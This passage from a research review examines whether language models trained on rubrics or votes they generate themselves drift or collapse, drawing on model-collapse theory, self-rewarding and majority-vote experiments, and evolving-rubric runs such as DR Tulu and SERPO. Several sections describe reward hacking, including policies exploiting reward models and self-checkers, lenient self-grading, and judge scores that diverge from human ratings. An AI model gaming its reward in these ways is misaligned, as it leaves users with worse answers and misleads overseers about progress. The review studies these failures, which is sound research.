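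*Context Collapse* (2026) extends the result by showing that accumulation prevents collapse almost surely and not only on average. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that fast-growing samples can also keep the error finite. In its example of estimating a Gaussian mean, doubling the sample at every generation limits the final squared error to $2/n$. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) considers fresh real data that arrive unlabelled among the synthetic data. The Gaussian estimates converge on the truth if the share of real data is fixed, however small, or falls to zero slowly enough. However, convergence of the mean slows once synthetic data exceed half of each batch, and it becomes arbitrarily slow as the real share approaches zero.

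These results support the complaint in *Position* (2025) that many prominent predictions of collapse assume all earlier data is deleted, which rarely happens in practice. They also suggest that the fixed parts of a rubric may play a role similar to that of the original data here. DR Tulu's persistent criteria and the human-written rubrics of Rezaei and colleagues likewise stay in force for the whole run. However, a bound on average error doesn't guarantee that rare details survive. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues accumulated data for a model that generates faces, the images still varied in broad features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

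### Where the analogy fails

In a rubric loop, GRPO only makes the higher-scoring of the eight reports somewhat more likely; it doesn't refit the policy to them. Sampling noise affects the direction of the update, but the policy doesn't lose everything the eight reports left out, as a refitted model would. The 37% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how fast a rubric would drift over DR Tulu's 4,000 steps.

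In model collapse, any loss of variety is an error because the target is the original distribution. Reward training, however, has to narrow the distribution to make bad answers rarer, so whether the loss of variety is a fault depends on what the reward favours.

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a more closely related failure. A reward model learns from feedback on the policy's outputs, the policy trains against that reward model, and the cycle repeats. The policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates, and feedback on those outputs can reinforce the same errors. The paper distinguishes this exploitation from the passive drift of model collapse. Standard training treats the reward as fixed at each update, so it ignores how the policy's outputs will change the next reward model. In the paper's small-scale tests,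 this failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people value.

The proofs assume that the reward model has a single best fit to the data and is retrained almost to that fit between policy updates. DynamicRubric and EvoLM come closest to this setup because they train their rubric generators. DR Tulu's generator is frozen, so the policy can change the reports given to the generator but not its parameters.

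### Selecting among outputs

Selection enters the mathematics in Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. A user sees $K$ outputs and keeps one, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r(x)$ is its reward. The next model learns only from the kept outputs. When $K$ is large, the new distribution is

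$$p_{t+1}(x)=p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

This is much closer to reinforcement learning, because $t$ rounds of such curation give the same distribution as reward training with a penalty of strength $1/t$ on divergence from the starting model.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of $e^{r}$ rises at every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until the variance vanishes. The model ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as at the start. A reward that scores two styles equally therefore doesn't change their balance, apart from sampling noise, which the proof doesn't cover. The reward can systematically narrow the range of styles only if it favours one of them, directly or indirectly. In one experiment, the reward for a generated image was a classifier's confidence in its own label,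 whatever that label was. The classifier was more confident about some kinds of object, and the proportions of the ten kinds became steadily more uneven. This is a good model of style drift, because a criterion such as "clearly organised" could favour tables in the same indirect way.

When two-thirds of the training data were real images, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. The accompanying theorem limits how far the model can move from the reference data, but it applies only if curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, or less than an eighth when each output is chosen from eight candidates. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), a limited amount of real data failed to protect a model against deliberately misleading curation.

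Ferbach and colleagues keep the reward fixed, whereas an evolving rubric changes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let the preferences move too. They represent a user's preferences as a vector $w_t$ in a space of output features, and after each round they shift it towards the average features of the new model's outputs:

$$w_{t+1}=(1-\beta)\,w_t+\beta\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

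If the rubric takes the place of $w_t$, this describes a standard that gradually becomes a description of the model's usual answers. Without reference data, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and the preferences match it exactly. An output is certain to take over if it starts with a large enough share and the preferences are already close to it. With enough reference data, there is only one equilibrium, and the loop reaches it from any starting point.

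With the sharpness of users' choices set to 1, the theorem requires more than 99.7% reference data. But in an experiment with much sharper choices, 90% reference images kept all ten classes close to their equal shares for 20 rounds. With no reference images, a model whose users initially preferred aeroplanes went from about 10% aeroplanes to over 95%, and one whose users preferred cats shifted similarly towards cats.

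Those runs are weaker evidence about moving standards than they appear. The preferences moved by only 1% of the gap per round, and they already favoured the class that won. Aeroplanes came to dominate in the same way when Ferbach and colleagues kept the reward fixed. The theorem covers preferences that follow the model, but it assumes this behaviour rather than proving it. A rubric generator looks for differences between reports, so its rubrics could favour either a common feature or a rare one.

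### A model with two styles

A small calculation shows how much depends on which of the two it favours. Suppose a policy ends its reports either with a summary table or with a closing paragraph, and readers find both equally useful. Tables start at a share $p$ of 55%. The log-odds of a table are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 0.20 at the start. By Ferbach and colleagues' formula, a reward advantage for one style adds a constant to its log-odds at each step. Let the criteria favour whichever style is more common by 0.5:

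$$\ln\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+0.5$$

After four steps, the log-odds are 2.20 and 90% of answers use tables, with no benefit to readers. The table below compares this case with three variants.

| Step | Criteria favour the majority style | Criteria favour the rarer style | Majority favoured, plus an indifferent anchor of equal weight | Majority favoured, but half the training outputs come from an evenly mixed reference set |
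|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 67% | 43% | 61% | 58% |
| 2 | 77% | 55% | 67% | 60% |
| 3 | 85% | 43% | 72% | 61% |
| 4 | 90% | 55% | 77% | 61% |

If the criteria favour the rarer style, the drift reverses. Tables fall to 43%, which makes them the rarer style, so the next criteria favour them and their share keeps returning towards the middle. A share of 90% would also move back towards the middle.

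The anchor in the fourth column is an external score that counts for half the reward. It halves the advantage of tables to 0.25 per step, so they reach 77% after four steps and 90% after eight. Because the score is the same for both styles, it slows the drift but cannot stop it. Reference outputs instead pull the policy itself back towards an even mix, and the share of tables settles at about 61%. The guarantees for retained data concern this second kind of anchor, whereas DR Tulu's documents and persistent criteria enter through the reward. A penalty on divergence from the starting model works more like the reference outputs. With a constant reward advantage of 0.5 and a penalty of strength 1, the total shift in log-odds is 0.5, and tables stop at 67%.

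GRPO makes the indifferent anchor weaker still. Like a criterion that every report meets, a constant anchor leaves the advantages unchanged, so if only style separates the reports, the drift doesn't slow down. The anchor dilutes the preference for tables only if its scores vary. If they vary as much as the style scores and independently of them, the push towards tables falls by 29% and the share reaches 83% after four steps. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, cite a similar effect from earlier work: when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's normalization cancels the weight that a designer gives to an additional reward.

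Pruning limits the drift only once tables are already common. DR Tulu deletes the table criterion when all eight reports in a group have a table, which happens in about 1% of groups when 55% of reports have tables and in 43% of groups when 90% do. Deleting the criterion removes its pressure toward tables, but nothing restores the paragraphs.

The model also shows why consistent preferences matter more than random ones. If a coin toss decided at each step whether the criteria favoured tables or paragraphs, the log-odds would typically need 16 steps to move as far as they move here in four. If each of the 32 questions in a DR Tulu batch had its own toss, the effects would mostly cancel out, unlike those of a preference that the generator applies to every question.

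### Two theories of self-derived reward

The toy model takes the criteria's preference as given. Two theories from 2026 analyse rewards that a policy derives entirely from itself, and they appear to reach opposite conclusions.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the current policy gives it. In each round, the policy generates pairs of answers and is then trained towards the more probable answer in each pair, without moving too far from its previous version. In the ideal case, this raises all the probabilities to some power above one and rescales them, which multiplies the log-odds between any two answers by that power. If the power is two in each round, an answer that starts at 55% against a single alternative reaches 96% after four rounds.

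Their main quantity is the policy condition number, $\kappa=\mathbb{E}_x[1/\pi(y^*|x)]$, where $y^*$ is the policy's own most likely answer to question $x$. If the most likely answer to every question has a probability of 1%, $\kappa$ is 100. They first prove that a single round can fail badly when $\kappa$ is large compared with the number of samples $n$. More rounds help. Let $F_T$ be the share of questions on which the policy's top answer still has a probability of $1-\delta$ or less after $T$ rounds. With high probability, and leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, $F_T$ is at most

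$$\frac{1}{\gamma\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}}+\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the starting condition number, $c$ is the top answer's lowest probability on any question in any round, and $\gamma$ is its smallest lead over the runner-up in log-probability. The last term is the effect of a poor start, and it shrinks exponentially. With $n=10{,}000$ and $c=0.01$, each extra round divides it by about 3.3.

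Hwang and Hwang study rewards for agreement, including the majority vote used in test-time reinforcement learning. They model how the probabilities of $n$ possible answers to one question change under such a reward combined with exploration, meaning any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers. In one case, the reward is the chance that another sample agrees, and exploration pulls the probabilities towards equality with strength $c_e$. They prove that this case has three regimes. When $c_e$ is below $1/n$, only policies concentrated on one answer are stable, and almost every starting policy ends up concentrated on the answer that was initially most common. When $c_e$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$, the policy spreads out evenly. Between these boundaries, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten possible answers, the outcome depends on the starting policy. Raising the sampling temperature changes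 only the speed of collapse.

| | Fu and colleagues | Hwang and Hwang |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The policy's log-probability for the answer | Agreement with the policy's other answers |
| Setting | Finite samples, averaged over questions | One question at a time, exact gradients |
| Main assumptions | The model class contains the ideal policy; the top answer keeps a minimum probability and a clear lead in every round | A softmax policy over a fixed set of answers; exploration treats all answers alike |
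| What counts as failure | Too little probability on the policy's own top answer | Commitment to one answer |

The last row explains most of the disagreement. Suppose a policy gives the wrong storage time for insulin in 60% of its answers and the right one in 40%. Without exploration, training with either reward pushes the share of wrong answers towards 100%. Fu and colleagues' condition number improves from 1.67 to its best possible value of 1, so this is success by their theorem, but Hwang and Hwang classify it as collapse. If the 60% answer had been right, the same process would have made the policy more accurate. The two theories therefore predict largely the same outcome, but neither can establish whether it is desirable. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds do not fit any external preference. Their assumptions about confidence and margin also apply to every round, so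 part of the stability the theorem is meant to explain is already assumed.

Exploration doesn't correct the wrong majority either. Hwang and Hwang prove that if the training treats all answers alike, the order of their probabilities never changes. Exploration can keep the 40% answer among the samples, where a verifier might find it, but can't make it the most probable. Keeping it there also requires a strong enough exploration term. In groups of eight, a bonus for rare answers needs a weight above about 0.51 if it is added before GRPO's normalization, and above about 1.4 if it is added afterwards and the answers are free-form. Their tests on mathematics problems roughly matched these thresholds.

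### What changes with a rubric

Neither theory covers rubrics. Two long reports are almost never identical, so there is no majority report to agree with, and the probability of a whole report depends on its length and phrasing as well as its content. The results could apply to one feature at a time, such as whether a report has a table, but a rubric combines many features and the same policy answers every question, so training on one feature or question can affect the others. When Hwang and Hwang trained a language model on 64 multiple-choice questions at once, it mostly committed to the same letter on all of them, which the one-question theory doesn't predict.

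More importantly, a rubric need not treat all answers alike. A generator with access to the correct storage time, from training or from a retrieved leaflet, can write a criterion that rewards the 40% answer. The theorem about preserved order then no longer applies, and a minority answer can overtake the majority. Where SERPO and EvoRubric select criteria by agreement with the current ranking or with other rubrics from the same policy, they are closer to the theories. But even there, a frozen generator, a screening model or a larger judge can introduce a preference that doesn't depend on how common an answer is. The more a rubric loop's criteria draw on information other than answer frequencies in the rollouts, the less closely the loop resembles the theorems.

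One limit from the curation results does apply to rubrics. Each round of selection multiplies an answer's existing probability, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero under any reward. Facts that the policy almost never includes are in nearly the same position. Training the policy directly on a reference report that gives advice about frozen insulin can teach it to include that advice, but a criterion that rewards the advice can't do so until a rollout happens to contain it.

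## Experiments with models that reward themselves

Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on rewards the models produced themselves, and some of the runs lasted long enough to show an early gain followed by a collapse. None of the runs used criteria written from the model's own answers, so they are analogies for a rubric loop, not direct tests of one.

### A model that grades its own answers

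In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. For each prompt, the researchers trained the model to prefer the answer with the highest average score to the one with the lowest. The improved model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

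The researchers describe three iterations, but the first used only the human-written data, so the model rewarded itself in only two. GPT-4 compared each version's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the model's win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers also did a blind comparison on 50 instructions and found that later versions had a larger advantage over the baseline. The model also became slightly better at grading. Its ranking of pairs of human-written answers matched people's ranking 78.7% of the time after the first iteration and 81.7% after the third.

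The average answer grew to 2.3 times its original length. Neither comparison controlled for length, so part of the gain may be style drift. Scores on some conventional tests fell, for example from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of difficult science questions. The loop also relied on another company's model, Claude 2, which compared checkpoints within each round to decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether longer runs would lead to reward hacking.

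The grading prompt was a short, human-written rubric that stayed the same in every round. An answer earns the fourth point only if it is "clearly written from an AI Assistant's perspective", so the rubric openly rewards a style. It has no criterion that favors long answers, and its fifth point rules out extraneous information, so the growth in length probably came from how the model applied the criteria. The same could happen with an evolving rubric. If the model favored tables but the criteria didn't mention them, reading the criteria wouldn't reveal that preference.

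*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the procedure for four rounds with Llama 3 8B and made two changes. When several answers had similarly high scores, the shortest became the preferred one. The model also compared pairs of its own gradings and, in the first two rounds, trained on the ones it judged more accurate. Four rounds with only the length rule raised the length-adjusted win rate from 22.9% to 35.5%, and four rounds with both changes raised it to 39.4%, with little increase in answer length. When the researchers dropped the length rule for the fourth round, the ordinary win rate rose by 0.7 points and the length-adjusted rate fell by 0.8. These differences are small, but they show how longer answers can look like progress when an evaluation ignores length.

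Training the grader made it more lenient. The researchers had successive versions of the grader score answers from the original Llama model, and the average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Because the answers came from the same model, the rise reflects a change in the grader's standard. When the model compared two gradings that gave different scores, it chose the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last.

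This kind of leniency is less of a threat to most rubric loops. A frozen judge can't become more lenient during training, and raising every answer's score equally has no effect under GRPO. Leniency would do harm only if good and mediocre answers both received the maximum score.

Researchers could use the same testing method for rubrics by storing a set of answers and grading them with rubrics from several points in a training run. The results would be easier to interpret than a total out of five, because the rubrics would show which criteria had appeared, disappeared or become easier to meet.

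### Training by majority vote

Zuo and colleagues introduced Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL) in 2025 for problems with a short final answer. The policy attempts each problem many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward of 1. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, a single attempt was right more often than the majority vote over 64 attempts had been before, so the model must have learned to do more than repeat its initial majority answer to each problem.

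*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same model and a similar reward for longer runs on three sets of problems. Accuracy was measured on separate competition problems. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, and on two of the training sets it roughly matched a model trained with the true answers. On the third, DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked between steps 400 and 600 and then fell sharply. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came between a third and just over half of the way through the first pass, and repeated training on the same problems can't explain the fall.

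As accuracy fell, the reward jumped and the model's outputs suddenly diverged from the base model's. Shafayat and colleagues read the outputs and found almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a less garbled example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. At step 846, it answered 0 to a chemistry problem and a mechanics problem. Its working contained the correct result each time, but the vote counted only the final answer, and all the attempts agreed on 0.

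He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested whether better settings could prevent this. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of rollouts and penalty on divergence for five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. The most stable ones lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the problems. The symptoms depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, which a monitor that checked only for growing length would have missed. Rewarding low uncertainty led to repetitive text.

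The table compares the main majority-vote runs. The measures in its last two columns use true answers that were not part of the reward.

| Run | Model | Training problems | Gain | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 | Accuracy about doubled at the peak | After steps 400–600 |
| He and colleagues, large set | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | About 17,000 | Matched or beat training with true answers early on | Around step 1,000 with the most stable settings |
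| He and colleagues, small sets | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32 or 128 | Performance stayed stable | None in 600 steps |
| Wilson and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 29,000 | Single-attempt accuracy up 24 points by step 20, against 26 with true answers | None by step 20 |

He and colleagues explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever answer the model already prefers for each problem. They trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for low uncertainty instead of a vote. For 22 of them, training did not change whether the model's most likely answer was correct. Hwang and Hwang's theory predicts something similar for voting. But an explanation that treats each problem separately doesn't account for a model that answers 0 to everything, or for their language model that mostly chose the same letter for every question.

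A rubric would make such a complete collapse harder. An answer of 0 would fail a criterion that requires the correct mass of sucrose, and a single text can't meet the specific criteria for thousands of different questions. General criteria are more vulnerable, because a policy could meet "is clearly organised" or "acknowledges uncertainty" with the same template in every report. A rubric loop might therefore converge on a template while the subject matter still varied.

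He and colleagues also ran an experiment that is close to a rubric with one criterion. In a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the model checked its own solutions, and its verdict was the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the policy had begun to exploit the checker, but their accuracy then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. Training on low uncertainty gave worse results. These results are encouraging for rubrics whose criteria a model can check reliably, but reaching the target is all a solution to this puzzle has to do, so the criterion could not leave anything out.

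### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Wrong votes contribute to the collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the share of correct labels declined steadily before performance fell sharply, and training became stable when the researchers removed the wrong labels. Research reports have no answer key to check the labels against, so that early warning isn't available. The jump in reward that Shafayat and colleagues saw would also be hard to recognise while the rubric was changing.

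Wrong votes alone do not cause a collapse, however. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its initial majority answer was almost always wrong, and it still improved on separate competitions. The size of the training set mattered more. Runs on 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while those on 512 or more collapsed.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest that small training sets protect against collapse because all the attempts soon agree, so the reward stops varying and learning stops. In their account, a large set keeps supplying new problems on which the attempts disagree, and giving the same answer to everything becomes an easy way to make them agree. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tested this idea by removing the part of the learned change that all problems shared. This prevented the collapse, and restoring the shared part brought it back. DR Tulu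 has about 9,000 questions, well above the training set sizes that gave protection.

Wilson and colleagues measured how much shared errors matter. At normal batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest comes from the other problems in the batch. Wrong labels that push in unrelated directions therefore largely cancel out. The researchers showed this by reversing about 20% of the correct rewards for a fixed set of responses in two ways. When they chose which rewards to reverse at random, the expected update still pointed in the right direction, with a cosine similarity of about 1 to the update from true answers. When they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right, the similarity fell to 0.29. Reversing 31% by the same rule gave −0.13, so training pushed slightly away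 from correct answers.

These measurements support the contrast between random and consistent preferences in the two-style model. They also suggest that style drift builds up more readily than drift in errors, since an error such as a wrong storage time for insulin affects only one question. Shared preferences don't always do serious harm, since the update from a learned reward model with consistent preferences of its own still had a similarity of 0.98 to the true update. The measurements provide little evidence about blind spots, because a requirement missing from every rubric doesn't push the policy in any direction.

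There are also reasons to expect errors to cancel less in a rubric loop. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the signal shared by correct labels starts to dominate at around 37 to 50 problems per batch, and DR Tulu uses 32 questions. They also warn that errors can accumulate when training returns to the same problems, as DR Tulu does about 14 times. These thresholds come from mathematics problems and may differ for reports. The training runs were also short, and even over nine steps the errors accumulated slightly faster than random ones would have.

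### Attempts to stabilise the vote

Shafayat and colleagues prevented the collapse by taking all the labels from the base model before training began. The model performed about as well as it did with changing labels at their best, which suggests that updating the labels helped little. However, Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, labels from the frozen base model were almost as accurate as current ones but delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current labels. Freezing may therefore make training safer but slower. A frozen rubric generator is more flexible than a stored label because it can respond to new answers.

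Researchers can also use a small amount of outside information to decide when to stop training. In the DAPO run, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every held-out set, so true answers to 1% of the problems were enough to find a good stopping point. For reports, experts could rate a small set at regular intervals. Their ratings would not improve the criteria, but they could show when training had stopped helping.

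*Co-rewarding* (2025) kept the labels current but compared answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it. On three Qwen models, performance declined sharply with ordinary majority voting but remained stable with this method. A rubric generator could draw its criteria from answers to a paraphrase, which might filter out habits that depend on the exact wording. This approach would not help with advice that the policy leaves out however the question is phrased.

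Hwang and Hwang tried to preserve variety in TTRL by adding a bonus for rare answers. More correct answers survived among the samples, and the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right went up, but the accuracy of a single attempt went down. That drop matters for a research agent that delivers only one report.

### Essay revision without training

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model's scores can diverge from human scores even when its weights never change. The same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, acted as both author and judge. The judge scored a college application essay and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. The experiment started with 23 essays by real applicants and used a fixed, human-written rubric covering conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details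 and style. Three human raters scored each version with the same rubric, and no rater saw two versions of the same essay.

With GPT-3.5, the judge's overall scores rose and then levelled off at a high value, while the human scores fell at the last revision. The judge and the human raters both reported continued improvement on only one item, conventions. On the other three, the human scores levelled off after the first revision or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap between its scores and the human scores was smaller, and the human scores were still rising towards the end.

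The written rubric did not prevent the divergence, but scoring each item separately showed where it occurred. The judge was most reliable on the item that needed the least interpretation. In a rubric for research reports, criteria such as "analyses the evidence in depth" may therefore drift further from human judgement than criteria that name a specific fact.

The judge's suggestions also resemble the criteria in an evolving rubric, since the judge based them on the author's latest text and the author then tried to satisfy them. But they never became part of the rubric, so the experiment can't show what happens when such criteria accumulate or when a policy trains on them.

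Shared history seems to have been an important cause. A second GPT-3.5 judge, which used the same rubric but saw only one version of an essay at a time, gave scores close to the human ones. The gap was clear when the author and the main judge saw the same number of earlier versions, but not statistically significant when one saw more than the other. The judge in DR Tulu is more like the second judge because it sees one answer at a time. The rubric generator is more exposed to shared history because it also reads the existing criteria.

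## Training runs with evolving rubrics

Several groups have trained policies on criteria written by a generator, which either draws them from the policy's answers or learns to write them by comparing those answers. None reports a collapse like the one that followed majority voting. In most of their runs, scores on measures outside the training loop rose over the period tested. However, only DR Tulu searches and writes research reports.

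### Scores outside the loop

Shao and colleagues tested DR Tulu on four benchmarks that require long answers. HealthBench has medical questions, ResearchQA has scholarly questions from 75 fields, ScholarQA-CS2 has questions that require synthesizing scientific literature, and DeepResearchBench has general research tasks. Humans wrote or checked the grading rubrics for all four.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | Step 1,000 | Final model |
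|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 85.8 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearchBench | 39.0 | 40.1 | 45.4 |
| Average | 54.5 | 59.6 | 65.6 |

(The published tables give the first average as 53.9, but the four scores average 54.5.)

About two-thirds of the early gain came from ScholarQA-CS2, which scores citations as well as content. After step 1,000, the largest gain was on HealthBench, at 10.6 points. The HealthBench gain is the best available evidence against severe drift in a research agent, because experts wrote the benchmark's rubrics without reference to DR Tulu's answers. A higher score therefore means the answers contain more of what those experts asked for. The agent could still have a blind spot, because a score of 52.8 is low enough that there may be some advice it never gives.

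The agent also improved at short questions with known answers, although its reinforcement learning used only long-form questions. Accuracy on WebWalkerQA, which requires browsing websites, rose from 31.9% to 39.0%, and the average over three such tests rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. A habit such as ending with a summary table can't raise these scores, so the agent must have become better at finding facts.

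SERPO is a stricter test because training uses no outside signal beyond the questions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 30 passes over 500 HealthBench questions, which raised its score on the benchmark from 32.3 to 49.8. GPT-5.1 graded the answers with the official rubrics, which SERPO did not use in training. When the researchers trained the same model with a stronger judge and the official rubrics, it reached 56.1, so SERPO achieved about 74% of the gain from outside supervision. In the three other combinations of model and benchmark, the share was between 67% and 87%.

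Both models also improved on all four benchmarks that SERPO had not trained on, but by only 2.6 points on average, compared with 18.3 points on the training questions. Two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, where a judge's taste doesn't affect the score. The models gained 0.9 and 1.5 points on MedQA, a medical exam, and 6.1 and 2.0 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. SERPO may therefore have taught the models more about how to write answers to particular questions than about medicine in general. However, the runs with outside supervision specialised even more, gaining only 1.1 points on average across the same eight comparisons and less than SERPO on every one.

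One SERPO run continued to 45 passes, and its HealthBench score rose by another 3.6%, to about 51.6. Wang and colleagues extrapolated linearly from the last five passes and projected that SERPO would match the externally supervised run near pass 99. They present this as a description of the trend, and the run stopped well before pass 99. At 48 questions per step, 45 passes amount to about 470 steps. Majority voting on large problem sets collapsed between steps 400 and 1,000, so this run may have ended too early to show a similar decline.

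A longer experiment, with 30 passes over HealthBench and then 30 over ResearchQA, compared SERPO with a voting method that rewards widely shared claims. During the second stage, the voting method reached 47.8 on HealthBench and 69.9 on ResearchQA but finished at 41.6 and 63.8. SERPO finished at 51.4 and 75.8, within half a point of its best scores. Scores therefore held up better when the reward came from rubrics than when it came from agreement among answers, even though the model itself produced both rewards.

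*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* repeated EvoLM's training procedure, and the model's average score on five benchmarks barely changed between step 500 (60.8) and step 1,000 (61.0). This could be a sign of drift, but it could also reflect the tests, which mostly measure school mathematics and factual knowledge. The model already scored 95.8% on the mathematics test, and rubric training without search is unlikely to teach it many obscure facts. A parallel run with criteria from another source could have separated the two explanations, but the benchmark check did not include one.

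### Evolving criteria against fixed ones

To test whether the evolving criteria caused the rise in score, Shao and colleagues trained another agent with only the initial search-based criteria. The agent with evolving criteria scored up to two points higher on the average of three benchmarks, and its lead grew during training. If the evolving criteria had been drifting towards the agent's own habits, the other agent should have started to catch up. Both agents also beat one trained on random rewards, an important control because earlier work found that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is meaningless.

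The evolving run kept the initial criteria, so the experiment tests the effect of adding rollout-based criteria to an independent list, not of replacing the list with them. Two points is also a small part of the full run's 11-point gain, which suggests that the fixed criteria and the auxiliary rewards could have produced most of that gain.

Evolving the rubrics mattered more in SERPO. When Wang and colleagues kept each question's first rubric for the whole run, Qwen3-4B scored 43.5 on HealthBench instead of 49.8. Its answers also grew to 2.29 times the length of the untrained model's, compared with 1.38 times for full SERPO, so fixed rubrics produced more style drift here. A likely reason is that longer answers meet more of the criteria on a fixed list, whereas a generator can add criteria against padding and SERPO vetoes some candidate criteria that correlate too strongly with length. The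 model trained on fixed rubrics scored slightly higher on another medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med, with 63.6 against 62.5.

Wang and colleagues also used the rubrics to guide the model's answers without training it. With fixed rubrics, Qwen3-4B scored 27.1 on HealthBench and 58.2 on ResearchQA. With evolved rubrics, it scored 32.1 and 65.5. The evolved criteria were therefore better guides to what the official rubrics reward, even though the model had derived them from its own answers. But with no rubric, the model scored 32.3 on HealthBench, so on medical questions the evolved rubrics only made up for the harm done by the fixed ones.

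In EvoRubric's experiments, evolving the rubric with an untrained generator barely improved scores. Guan and colleagues compared a fixed rubric with criteria that a frozen generator, the same size as the policy, wrote from the policy's rollouts. With the generated criteria, the average over five medical, writing and science benchmarks rose from 52.9 to 53.2 for the 8-billion-parameter policy and by 0.02 points for the 14-billion-parameter one. Access to the rollouts didn't help much unless the generator was also good at turning them into criteria.

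### The choice of generator

The most relevant comparison for drift is between a rubric generator that shares the policy's knowledge and one that doesn't. Shao and colleagues came close to this when they replaced both GPT-4.1 as generator and GPT-4.1-mini as judge with Qwen3-8B, the model they had built DR Tulu from. After 1,000 steps, the agent averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 in the main run. They conclude that the method does not depend on a stronger model.

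The benchmark scores support a narrower conclusion, because 84% of the Qwen run's improvement came from ScholarQA-CS2. The agent gained only 1.6 points on HealthBench, 0.7 on ResearchQA and 0.1 on DeepResearchBench. The main run also made most of its early gains on ScholarQA-CS2, and its large gains elsewhere came after step 1,000. The Qwen comparison stops at that step, so it doesn't test whether a generator that shares the policy's gaps would have supported the later improvement. The Qwen generator also saw only the final answers, because its context was too short for the search results. Some of the 1.3-point difference may therefore come from the missing documents rather than the weaker model.

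Qwen3-8B stayed frozen in this experiment. Shao and colleagues leave for future work a setup in which the model under training serves as its own generator and judge. That setup would be the most direct test of self-referential drift in a research agent.

Guan and colleagues let the policy write its own criteria, though without search. The table shows their medical results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over three training runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers. It is from a different model family than both the policy and the training judge.

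| Source of the criteria | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.2 | 49.3 |
| Fixed list from the untrained Qwen3-8B | 38.9 | 53.0 |
| Frozen Qwen3-8B, from rollouts | 39.5 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1, from rollouts | 42.3 | 52.9 |
| The policy, with no reward for writing good criteria | 41.6 | 49.9 |
| The policy, with a reward for writing good criteria | 45.1 | 53.8 |

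The trained policy was a better generator than GPT-4.1, at least on HealthBench. On LLMEval-Med its lead was 0.8 points, about the same as the standard deviation between its own training runs. The version in the fifth row had the same screening, memory and selection rules as the full method but had not been trained to write criteria, and it did worse than GPT-4.1 on both benchmarks. The advantage therefore came from learning to write criteria and not just from the other components.

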